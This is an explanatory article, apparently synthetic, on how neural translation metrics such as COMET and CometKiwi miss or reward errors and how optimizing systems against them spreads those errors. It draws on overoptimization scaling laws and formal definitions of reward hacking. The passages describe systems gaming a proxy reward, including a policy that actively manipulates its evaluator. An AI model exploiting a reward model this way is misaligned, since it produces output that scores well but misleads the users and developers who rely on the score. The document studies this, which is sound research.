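# Blind Spots of Neural Translation Metrics and What They Predict about Reward Model Exploitation

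## How translation metrics work and how they become rewards

Machine translation metrics are programs that score translations. Developers rely on them because human evaluation is slow and costly, and a team may want to compare many versions of a translation system in a week. Neural metrics, which now dominate research, are language models trained to predict the rating a human would give. They predict it fairly well on average, but do worse on particular errors, such as a wrong number, a wrong name, a dropped "not", or a detail with no basis in the source.

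For a long time this mattered mainly to people comparing finished systems. It matters more now that developers also use the metrics to train systems and to choose which translation a system outputs, because neither process penalizes errors that the metric misses.

Much of the evidence comes from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which runs competitions ("shared tasks") for translation systems and separate ones for metrics.

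### Counting shared words

The older metrics compare a system's output with a reference, a human translation of the same source text. BLEU, from 2002, computes the share of the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the reference, and penalizes output that is too short. chrF, from 2015, does much the same with runs of characters, so a word with the wrong ending still gets partial credit.

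Neither formula measures meaning. If the reference is "The bridge is safe", then "The bridge is secure" and "The bridge is unsafe" get the same BLEU score. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) cites this equal treatment of synonyms and antonyms as one of the weaknesses that neural metrics seem to reduce. But word overlap at least fails predictably. A wrong number always lowers the score, because the digits don't match. An empty output shares nothing with the reference, and output in the wrong script shares almost nothing, so both score at the bottom of the scale.

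BERTScore and YiSi-1 compare word vectors from a pretrained language model instead of the words themselves, but they are not trained on human ratings.

### COMET, step by step

COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known neural metric, and most others resemble it. It takes the source, the system's output and a reference translation, and turns them into one number in four steps.

1. *Encode.* A pretrained multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, processes each text separately. It has learned from text in many languages by filling in masked words. For every token (a word or piece of a word) each of its layers produces a vector.
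2. *Pool.* A weighted sum over the layers, with learned weights $\alpha_\ell$ and a learned scale $\mu$, gives one vector per token: $e_j=\mu\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell e_j^{(\ell)}$. A plain average over the tokens then gives one vector per text. Call these $s$, $h$ and $r$ for source, output and reference.
3. *Combine.* The metric joins the output and reference vectors with their element-wise products and absolute differences: $x=[h;\,r;\,h\odot s;\,h\odot r;\,|h-s|;\,|h-r|]$.
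4. *Regress.* A small feed-forward network maps $x$ to a score. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the mean squared error between that score and the human one.

The source vector $s$ enters only through products and differences. When Rei and colleagues added it on its own, correlation improved in 8 of 18 language pairs, by an average of 0.0009, so they left it out. They also trained a ranking variant, which learns to place the better of two translations closer to the source and the reference than the worse one.

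By the third step each text is a single vector, so the network that produces the score never compares output and reference word by word. A wrong digit can affect the score only by shifting an average over the whole sentence. The metric may still detect it, because the encoder processes words in context and one changed token can also move the vectors of its neighbours. The training objective is also a concern, because mean squared error sums over all the rated translations and an error that rarely occurs among them contributes little to the sum.

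COMET-22, the version most papers use, keeps this design with a larger encoder. Its scores run from 0 to 1, but a useless translation doesn't get 0. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that an anonymized online service's English–German translations averaged 0.837, fluent German sentences unrelated to the source averaged 0.373, and empty outputs averaged 0.335. A human rater following the guidelines would give an empty line zero, but COMET's training data probably contained no empty lines.

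### Scoring without a reference

Quality estimation (QE) scores a translation against the source text alone, without a human reference translation. This takes only a small change in architecture, as in CometKiwi, the QE version of COMET, which leaves the reference out of the input.

Removing the reference makes a large practical difference because references are scarce. Nobody has a human translation of the text a customer is about to submit, or of most text that could be used for training, but a QE metric can score all of it. Without a reference, however, the metric has no example of a correct translation and no indication of which language the output should be in. Zouhar and colleagues note that CometKiwi therefore can't distinguish the right target language from a wrong one.

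### The human ratings behind the scores

A neural metric can learn only what is in the human ratings it is trained on. The simplest rating scheme is Direct Assessment (DA), in which a rater gives each translation one number from 0 to 100. WMT began using a variant of it in 2017 and has since replaced it, but as of 2024 DA was still the largest source of training data.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) asks for much more. Trained raters mark every wrong span and give it a category and a severity, and the score follows by arithmetic. In the version that Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, describe, a minor error generally costs one point and a major error five. A major error therefore costs the same whether it garbles a film title or a drug dose. (Some versions have a further grade. The MQM scores that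 Rei and colleagues used counted a critical error as ten and took sentence length into account.)

Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a compromise in which raters mark error spans and their severities but skip the categories, then set an overall score on a slider, where 0 means "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect". WMT used ESA for 14 of its 16 language pairs in 2025. For 2026 it switched to a contrastive version, cESA, in which raters work on several translations of the same text side by side. The WMT26 (2026) task description specifies three at a time.

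All of these ratings are noisy. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators rate the same English–Japanese translations twice. Under standard ESA, two raters differed by 15.9 points on average, and a single rater differed from their own earlier score by 5.9. With clearer instructions and a stepped scale, the difference between raters fell to 13.4.

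Average ratings also differ across language pairs, and metrics learn these differences. In WMT data up to 2023, the average DA score was 0.91 (on a 0–1 scale) for Hindi–Bengali and 0.51 for German–Czech, partly because the competing systems differed in quality. In the 2024 COMET study, retraining COMET without the lowest-rated quarter of the English–German data raised its average score for an unchanged set of English–German translations from 0.770 to 0.790. So part of a COMET score reflects how highly translations for that language pair were rated in the training data.

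### How researchers judge a metric

Meta-evaluation is the testing of metrics themselves, and its usual form is a comparison with human ratings. At the system level the question is whether the metric ranks whole translation systems as the raters do, after averaging over many sentences. At the segment level it is whether the metric ranks individual translations as they do. (A segment is a sentence or, in recent WMT data, a paragraph.)

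Rei and colleagues used a segment-level measure that counts pairs of translations:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{Concordant}-\text{Discordant}}{\text{Concordant}+\text{Discordant}}$$

A pair is concordant when the metric gives the higher score to the translation that raters preferred. For English–German, the COMET version trained on MQM ratings reached a $\tau$ of 0.398, and BLEU reached 0.248. The share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$, so COMET ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and BLEU about 62%. The test data excluded pairs whose ratings were within 25 points of each other, so these were the easier pairs to order.

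WMT now uses two refinements. Soft pairwise accuracy, at the system level, checks whether the metric supports a difference between two systems with about the same statistical certainty as the human ratings do. The segment-level measure counts correct orderings among translations of the same source, with an adjustment for ties. Lavie and colleagues report these averages over the 14 language pairs with references in 2025:

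| Metric | Kind | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | character overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | word overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | neural, reference-based | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi-22 | neural, QE | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| GPT-4.1 | prompted language model | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Sentinel-cand | neural, output only | 0.572 | 0.494 |

Trained metrics had beaten word overlap in earlier years, and the organizers don't fully understand why they didn't in 2025. The source texts were longer and deliberately hard, the range of languages was wider, and some of the competing translation systems had been tuned on these metrics. Sentinel-cand, in the last row, is a probe that gets only the output, without source or reference, so it cannot measure accuracy. It still correlated with human ratings slightly better than CometKiwi did, so these correlations evidently depend partly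 on how good the text looks.

A good correlation can also hide a complete failure on a rare error. In an invented test set, 1,000 source sentences each have two translations. In 990 of the pairs, the translations differ in ordinary ways, such as word choice or grammar. In the other ten, one translation gives the wrong drug dose, "50 mg" instead of "15 mg", and raters prefer the other. We can compare three metrics on these pairs.

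| | Right on 990 ordinary pairs | Right on 10 dose pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric A | 700 | 0 | 70.0% |
| Metric B | 700 | 10 | 71.0% |
| Metric C | 720 | 0 | 72.0% |

Metric C wins, although it gets every single dose wrong. Metric B gains only one point for getting them all right.

Averaging a system's scores hides even more. Suppose a system makes the dose error in 10 of 1,000 sentences, and raters score each of those translations 20 while the metric scores it 90. The metric then overstates the system's average by 10 × 70 / 1,000 = 0.7 points. In the cESA campaign with three translations side by side, the averages of nine machine systems and a human translator ranged from 64.5 to 83.2, and only two of the nine gaps between adjacent averages were smaller than 0.7. An overstatement of that size would usually not change the ranking.

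For this reason, researchers also test metrics on errors they plant deliberately. These tests can reveal two kinds of failure, and the difference between them is important once someone optimizes the metric.

A *missed error* lowers the score little or not at all. When the 2024 COMET study replaced a service's Ukrainian translations with its Russian ones, COMET-22's average fell only from 0.832 to 0.807, while unrelated sentences in correct Ukrainian got 0.472. A *rewarded error* raises the score above that of a correct translation. Metrics A and C have this fault with doses, scoring the wrong dose higher than the correct one. Something similar occurs in real data, where CometKiwi scored an empty line higher than the online service's translation for 8 of 550 German–English sentences. Some of those eight translations may have been poor, but they were hardly worse than no translation at all.

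### The metrics in use in 2025 and 2026

COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22 remain standard points of comparison four years after their release. xCOMET, a larger relative with 3.5 or 10.7 billion parameters, gives a score and marks error spans, with or without a reference. Google's MetricX line serves the same purpose. Its latest version, described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025), converts the open language model Gemma 3 into an encoder and adds a regression head, so it keeps COMET's basic design. MetricX scores errors on a scale from 0 to 25, so lower is better. BLEURT, a learned metric from 2020 that encodes the output together with the reference, appears in many of the older optimization experiments.

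The other main approach is to ask a general-purpose language model for a rating. GEMBA does this with GPT models and TASER with a reasoning model. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) prompts GPT-5.4 for a score without a list of errors or a justification, and uses CometKiwi-22 and xCOMET-XL as baselines. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues) reports that prompted open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters beat traditional neural metrics at the system level.

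The older metrics are still in use. The planned baselines for WMT26 included BLEU, chrF and COMET-22 alongside GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Researchers also still use trained metrics without reference translations, as *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) does with xCOMET-XL and MetricX-24.

### Two ways to optimize a metric

A translation system defines a probability distribution over possible outputs $y$ for a source text $x$. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it produces, this distribution is called the *policy* and written $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the system's weights. A *reward model* produces the score that developers select or train the system to maximize. Any metric can serve as a reward model unchanged. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models for chatbots and evaluation metrics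 do largely the same job under different names.

One way to use a metric as a reward is to choose among outputs. The system generates a number of candidates and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. With a QE metric this is simple, since the metric needs only the source and the candidate. A reference-based metric needs something to stand in for the reference, and minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses the other candidates. Amrhein and Sennrich drew 100 samples per sentence and picked

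$$y^*=\operatorname*{argmax}_{h_i\in C}\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{h_j\in S}u(x,h_i,h_j),$$

where $u$ is the metric, $C$ the set of candidates and $S$ the set of stand-in references. They used the same 100 samples for both. The winner is the translation that the metric finds most similar, on average, to all the rest. That takes up to 10,000 comparisons per sentence, which is affordable with COMET because it encodes each text separately: the 100 samples need encoding only once. Amrhein and Sennrich also point out a complication, which is that COMET's designers neither trained nor designed it for comparisons with machine-made references.

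The alternative is to change the system's weights. The system samples translations, the metric scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The aim is to maximize the expected reward

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right],$$

where $R$ is the metric's score. If the metric needs a reference, $R$ depends on that too, and training can only use texts that have one. Minimum risk training and REINFORCE are two of the algorithms. According to Gehrmann, researchers first applied them with word-overlap rewards, and some systems learned to produce disfluent text that scored well. Metrics that compare meaning reduced that problem considerably, and a regular route developed from metric to reward. BLEURT took it quickly: publication and a WMT test in 2020, then a trial as a reward model in 2021.

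Selection doesn't change the policy. It only chooses among outputs the system already produces, and its effect ends when the developer turns it off. If the system makes an error once in 10,000 samples, that error will appear among 100 candidates for only about one sentence in 100. In training, if the error appears once and earns a high reward, the update makes it more probable, and the next round of samples comes from the changed policy.

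Both practices had reached the main WMT competition by 2025. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic scores may favour systems that rerank with QE or use MBR decoding. Lavie and colleagues note that some entrants had tuned their systems against automatic metrics, for example by using the metrics in a reward model.

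## When an error the metric misses becomes an error the system produces

Only some of the errors that a metric misjudges become more common when a system is tuned against it. Whether an error does depends largely on how the metric scores the faulty translation relative to a correct one, and on how often the system produced the faulty translation before tuning. Both quantities appear in a standard formula from reinforcement learning.

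### The odds of an error under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning for language models usually combines the reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting system. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, the average log-ratio between new and old probabilities. For a source text $x$ the objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[R(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right],$$

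where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. A small $\beta$ means strong optimization.

We can solve this by treating the probability of each output as a separate variable, with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives, as in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026),

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}=\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda-\beta}{\beta}.$$

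Exponentiating both sides and collecting everything that doesn't depend on $y$ into a constant $Z(x)$ gives the optimal policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(R(x,y)/\beta\right)}{Z(x)}.$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this as a Bayesian update, with the starting policy as the prior and the exponential as the evidence.

Now take a faulty translation $f$ and a correct translation $c$ of the same source. Dividing one probability by the other cancels $Z(x)$:

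$$\frac{\pi^*(f\mid x)}{\pi^*(c\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_0(f\mid x)}{\pi_0(c\mid x)}\cdot\exp\left(\frac{R(x,f)-R(x,c)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the two scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds don't change, so optimization leaves a completely missed error in place. If the faulty translation scores lower, its odds shrink. If it scores higher (a rewarded error), its odds grow exponentially with the score difference.

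Amrhein and Sennrich corrupted numbers, names and ordinary nouns in correct translations and recorded how far the score of an older COMET version fell. To give a sense of scale, the table applies the formula to their average drops, assuming $\beta=0.05$ and a system that makes each error in 5% of its translations.

| Corrupted word | Average score drop | Odds multiplied by | Error rate afterwards |
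|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.037 | 0.48 | 2.4% |
| Name | 0.068 | 0.26 | 1.3% |
| Noun | 0.232 | 0.01 | 0.05% |

Optimization roughly halves the errors in numbers and almost eliminates wrong nouns. The two errors were equally common before optimization, but afterward wrong numbers are nearly fifty times as common as wrong nouns. Although no type of error became more common, most of the remaining mistakes are in numbers and names.

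The value of $\beta$ is only illustrative. At $\beta = 0.2$ the factor for numbers is 0.83, and at 0.01 it is about 0.025. The table therefore implies that strong enough optimization removes even an error that the metric barely penalizes. But this depends on the assumption that every faulty translation competes with an otherwise identical correct one, and real samples rarely come in such pairs.

### How a missed error can still spread

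Two translations of the same sentence usually differ in wording as well as in errors, and wording can affect the score more. Amrhein and Sennrich compared two human translations of each source sentence and found that their scores differed by 0.111 on average, three times the drop for a wrong number. At $\beta=0.05$, a difference of that size multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring translation by 9.2. If that translation also has a wrong number, it still scores 0.074 higher than a correct translation with the other wording, so its odds are multiplied by 4.4.

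This doesn't yet make wrong numbers more common overall, because correct translations with the better-scoring wording gain even more. The overall rate rises if the error and the wording tend to occur together in the starting system. Suppose 20% of a system's translations use the better-scoring style, and 10% of those contain an error the metric misses completely. Among the other 80%, the error rate is 2%, so the overall rate is 3.6%. After optimization at $\beta=0.05$, the better-scoring style makes up 70% of the output, and the overall error rate more than doubles to 7.6%.

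If the error had been equally common in both styles, its rate wouldn't have changed. So a test that plants an error in an otherwise unchanged translation can't show whether the error will spread this way. Predicting that also requires knowing which features of the system's own output accompany the error. One plausible candidate is a fluent style that takes liberties with details.

### Rewarded errors under repeated selection

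How training can reward errors that a metric misses is easiest to see in RAFT (Reward rAnked FineTuning). *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied this method with QE metrics as the reward. In each round, the system translates each source sentence in a batch eight times. The metric scores the eight candidates, and the system is fine-tuned on the highest-scoring one. The next round samples from the updated system.

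Suppose that a system makes some error with probability $p$ in each sample, and that a translation with this error always beats one without it. The winner is free of the error only if all eight candidates are, so a system that imitates the winners perfectly has a new error rate of

$$p'=1-(1-p)^8.$$

The rate grows from 0.1% to 0.8% after one round, 6% after two, 40% after three and 98% after four. Each round multiplies the effective number of samples by eight, so four rounds have the same effect as picking the best of 4,096 samples from the original system.

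The calculation is simplified. It assumes that the error is equally likely for every source sentence, that a translation containing it always wins, and that the system reproduces the winners' error rate exactly. In practice, the error can't occur in some sentences, and a correct translation sometimes scores higher. Fine-tuning also moves a system only part of the way toward the winners' error rate. He et al. used small learning rates and 1,024 sentences per round, for 10 or 20 rounds depending on the model.

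If we relax the last assumption and let the system move a tenth of the way towards the winners in each round, the error rate rises from 0.1% to 1.4% after five rounds, 14% after ten and 67% after twenty. The growth is slower but has the same shape, and a developer who checked after five rounds might see nothing alarming. He et al. observed late surges of this kind in their training runs.

### Average sensitivity and the worst case

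The score drops in the table above are averages over many sentences, and an average can be small even when the scores of individual sentences change a lot. For example, the second of the two human translations scored on average only 0.022 higher than the first for German–English and 0.014 lower for English–German, because large gains on some sentences cancelled large losses on others.

Wrong numbers may behave in the same way. Suppose their effect on the score is normally distributed across sentences, with the published average of −0.037 and an assumed standard deviation of 0.1. A wrong number then raises the score in 36% of sentences. At $\beta=0.05$, applying the average drop to every sentence would halve the odds of the error, but when each sentence's own effect is used, the odds are multiplied by 3.5 on average. Because the exponential is convex, the sentences where the error raises the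 score increase this average far more than the others reduce it. By Jensen's inequality, the factor computed from the average drop is a lower bound on the average factor, and there is no corresponding upper bound.

Theory gives a similar result for best-of-$n$ selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ samples. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites results showing that the chosen output scores at least as high as a fresh random sample with probability $n/(n+1)$, but that its regret, the shortfall in true reward, can grow in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error.

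An example shows where the square root comes from. A metric scores 99% of outputs exactly right and overrates the other 1% by 0.5, so its root-mean-square error is only 0.05. But 100 samples contain at least one overrated output 63% of the time, and selection tends to pick it. When it does, the error on the chosen output is 0.5, or $0.05\times\sqrt{100}$. The win rate is still 99%, because the metric itself decides which output wins.

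### Errors that the system never samples

A high score for a strange output matters only if the optimizer can find that output. Selection can only choose among the system's own samples, but the limit on training is less clear. A language model gives every possible sequence of words some positive probability, so in principle any output can be found. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes outputs that are possible in this sense from those that will appear in a practical number of samples.

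The optimal policy can strongly favor an error that an actual training run may never sample. Suppose a faulty output has a probability of one in a million and scores a full point higher than the correct translation, whose probability is close to 1. At $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy favors the faulty output by 485 to 1. But a RAFT run with ten rounds, 1,024 sentences and eight candidates draws only 81,920 samples, so it has about an 8% chance of producing the faulty output, and it can't reward an output it never samples. An error with a probability of 0.1%, by contrast, should appear about eight times in the first round.

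Training can also lead a system to initially rare errors in stages. If adding one superfluous clause raises the score a little, the system learns to add one, and outputs with two or three become likely enough to sample. Wahi notes that parameter updates can make behaviour reachable even if it was extremely unlikely at the start.

The distance a policy has moved is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Wahi points out that a small shift can concentrate probability on an exploit close to the starting policy, while a larger one may lead to outputs that the evaluator judges correctly.

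### Goodhart's law and overoptimization curves

The general idea is older than machine learning. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar form, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

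Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens with language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by preference. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then optimized answers against the proxies with best-of-$n$ or reinforcement learning.

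The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and with constants $a$ and $b$ that differ between the two methods, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

For best-of-$n$ the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which grows very slowly, from about 1.2 for 8 samples to 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. According to the formula, the gold score peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If the gold score peaked at $n=8$, for example, the whole gain would be gone at roughly $n=335$.

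Larger proxies and more training data delayed the decline. A larger policy gained less from optimization but overoptimized by about the same amount. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same point, so divergence can't be used to compare the amount of optimization between the two methods. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

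They explain the shape of the curves with a taxonomy of Goodhart effects by Manheim and Garrabrant. In the *regressional* kind the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and selection favours lucky noise along with quality. When both are normally distributed, the fraction of the proxy's gain that is real is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

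With equal variances, half of the improvement is real. The gain is smaller than it looks but never turns into a loss, so this kind alone cannot explain the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the *extremal* kind, in which optimization produces outputs unlike the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. In the *causal* kind, a feature such as length correlates with quality but does not cause it. In the *adversarial* kind, the policy actively manipulates the proxy, which Gao and colleagues considered beyond the ability of 2022 models.

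Later work has extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of human feedback. In their model, with $M$ comparisons to train the proxy and a divergence of at most $K$, the true gain grows roughly as

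$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}.$$

Beyond a certain point, further optimization is useless without more feedback, and feedback helps very slowly. Doubling the attainable gain requires raising the number of comparisons, $M$, to about the fourth power. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the square root of $\log M$ fitted the peak gains closely, though for the smallest proxy plain $\log M$ did almost as well. The pattern held for best-of-$n$ and for the exponential formula from the start of this section.

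None of these experiments involved translation, and in both gold-model studies the judge was another neural network. If the gold model and the proxy miss the same error, the gold score won't fall when the error spreads. The curves also measure total quality, so they can't show which errors caused a decline.

A decline isn't inevitable, either. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount. It ranks outputs correctly, so selecting with it does no harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that even a proxy with little information about the true reward can be designed so that sufficiently limited optimization improves on the status quo, a result it calls Goldilocks' law.

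### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimizing a proxy is safe however the optimizer proceeds. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that the two rewards rank in opposite order:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)<J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

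where $J$ is again the expected reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the robot's owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot doesn't choose at random whether to clean a room. If it can choose at random, this proxy is hackable too. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the owner's measure, while always cleaning the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the owner's measure.

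Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the available policies include all small variations on some policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank them exactly as the true reward does or rate them all the same. They also claimed that a finite set of policies always allows other unhackable proxies, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected this result by adding a condition to exclude a degenerate case. It also derived the first result from a wider theory. Its geometric intuition is that if some small change to a policy raises one reward and lowers the other, the two rewards rank the original and changed policies in opposite orders.

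Training can vary a translation system's probabilities continuously, so the general result applies, and any metric whose ranking of systems differs at all from the true one is hackable. The definition is therefore too strict to separate good metrics from bad ones, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that we can't infer from hackability whether the resulting policy performs well or badly.

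Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition of reward hacking that is closer to practice. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the outputs of a base policy, and hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below that of the base policy. The proxy may be arbitrarily wrong about outputs that the base policy rarely produces. Translation metrics fit this definition of a proxy well, since researchers accept them for their correlation with human ratings on the output of existing systems.

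Laidlaw and colleagues also derive a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation under the base policy, and measure both rewards in standard deviations. Then

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ is a divergence from the base policy that penalizes large increases in an output's probability much more heavily than KL does. For best-of-$n$ without ties it equals $n^2/(2n-1)-1$. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5, the bound guarantees an improvement up to the best of 5 samples. From 6 samples on it guarantees nothing. True quality may well continue to rise after that, but the correlation no longer ensures it.

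In an experiment on language models, Laidlaw and colleagues again used a larger reward model as the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37. Optimization without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best $\chi^2$ penalty 16.94. By their definition, only the unpenalized run counts as hacking. But the definition concerns total reward, so a translation system that became more fluent and made more number errors would not count as hacked if raters preferred it overall.

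## What tests with planted errors and adversarial edits found

Challenge sets contain thousands of pairs, each with a good translation and a faulty one. A metric passes an item if it gives the good translation the higher score. The results depend on the type of error, the metric and, more than one might expect, how the testers built the pairs.

### How ACES works

*ACES*, the Translation Accuracy Challenge Set (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022), is the broadest of these sets, with 36,476 examples covering 68 kinds of error in 146 language pairs. Each example has a source sentence, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one. The good translation may have other flaws, but not the error being tested. Scripts generated most of the errors from existing test data, and the researchers wrote many of the subtler ones by hand.

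The score is the pair-counting measure $\tau$, with ties counted as failures. A $\tau$ of −1 could therefore mean that the metric scored the faulty translation higher every time, or that it gave both translations the same score every time. COMET and its relatives produce scores with many decimals and rarely tie, so for them $(1+\tau)/2$ is close to the share of pairs in the right order. Metrics with coarse scores lose points for ties, which is presumably why a random baseline with coarse scores got about −0.12 in most categories instead of 0.

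Amrhein and her co-authors also combine ten categories into an ACES-Score, with weights borrowed from MQM. Additions, omissions, mistranslations, and wording that is too specific or too general get a weight of 5. Punctuation gets 0.1, and everything else gets 1. Output in the wrong language also gets only 1, because language-identification software can catch it. The score ranges from −29.1 to 29.1, and a metric that fails every wrong-language pair loses only 2 points. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023) repeated the test on 33 metrics in a second paper, also titled *ACES*. CometKiwi scored highest, although it ordered only about a third of the wrong-language pairs correctly.

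### What a pairwise result leaves out

A pairwise test gives a preference and not the size of the penalty, and the effect of optimization depends on the size. Suppose metric A scores the faulty translation lower in every pair, but only by 0.001. Metric B scores it 0.2 lower in 80% of pairs and 0.05 higher in the rest. On a challenge set A gets 100% and B gets 80%. Yet at $\beta=0.05$, optimizing against A multiplies the odds of the error by 0.98, which leaves it almost untouched, while the average factor for B is 0.56. (B has its own problem, since in a fifth of the sentences the odds of the error nearly triple.)

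Amrhein and colleagues thought that a good metric should also separate the two scores by a sufficient margin. They left the study of margins to later work, partly because metrics use different scales. Amrhein and Sennrich had earlier measured the size of score differences for one version of COMET by using it in MBR decoding.

The share of correct pairs gives some evidence of whether a metric penalizes or rewards an error. If a metric misses an error completely, other differences between the two translations decide which one scores higher, and the share should be near 50%. A share far below 50% means that the metric usually scores the faulty translation higher, so the error is rewarded, at least within the test.

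### Results by type of metric

The table shows the share of pairs ordered correctly, calculated from the $\tau$ values in the 2023 rerun. "Overtranslation" means replacing a word with a more specific one, such as "car" with "BMW". "Untranslated" covers single words left in the source language and whole sentences copied from the source.

| Metric | Addition | Omission | Mistranslation | Over-translation | Untranslated | Wrong language |
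|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 82% | 89% | 58% | 15% | 89% | 85% |
| COMET-22 | 65% | 91% | 70% | 75% | 86% | 54% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 44% | 71% | 77% | 87% | 62% | 25% |
| MetricX-23 | 49% | 78% | 79% | 90% | 74% | 26% |
| CometKiwi (QE) | 77% | 96% | 81% | 88% | 45% | 35% |
| MetricX-23-QE | 52% | 84% | 83% | 89% | 69% | 15% |
| GEMBA-MQM (GPT-4) | 52% | 64% | 58% | 73% | 55% | 43% |

chrF handles additions and wrong-language output better than any neural metric in the table, because extra or foreign words don't match the reference. It fails on overtranslation for the same reason. There the faulty translation is the reference with one noun replaced, so it overlaps almost completely, while the good translation uses other words. The neural metrics have nearly the opposite profile.

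Newer and larger metrics are better at detecting mistranslations but no better overall. xCOMET-XXL does worse than the much smaller COMET-22 on additions, omissions and wrong-language output, and worse than the smaller xCOMET-XL on additions and omissions. An ensemble of one XL and two XXL models ordered 66% of the addition pairs correctly, more than either model alone.

GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to list errors, does poorly, though this may be partly an artefact, because scores based on a short list of errors often tie. Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*, extended the analysis to 50 metrics and prompted three weaker language models for scores, including GPT's Davinci-003 and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. These three did worse than string overlap, and their correlations were negative in every category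 when they had no reference. They are several generations older than the models in the planned baselines for WMT26, so the results are weak evidence about prompted metrics today.

### Fixed preferences behind an average of zero

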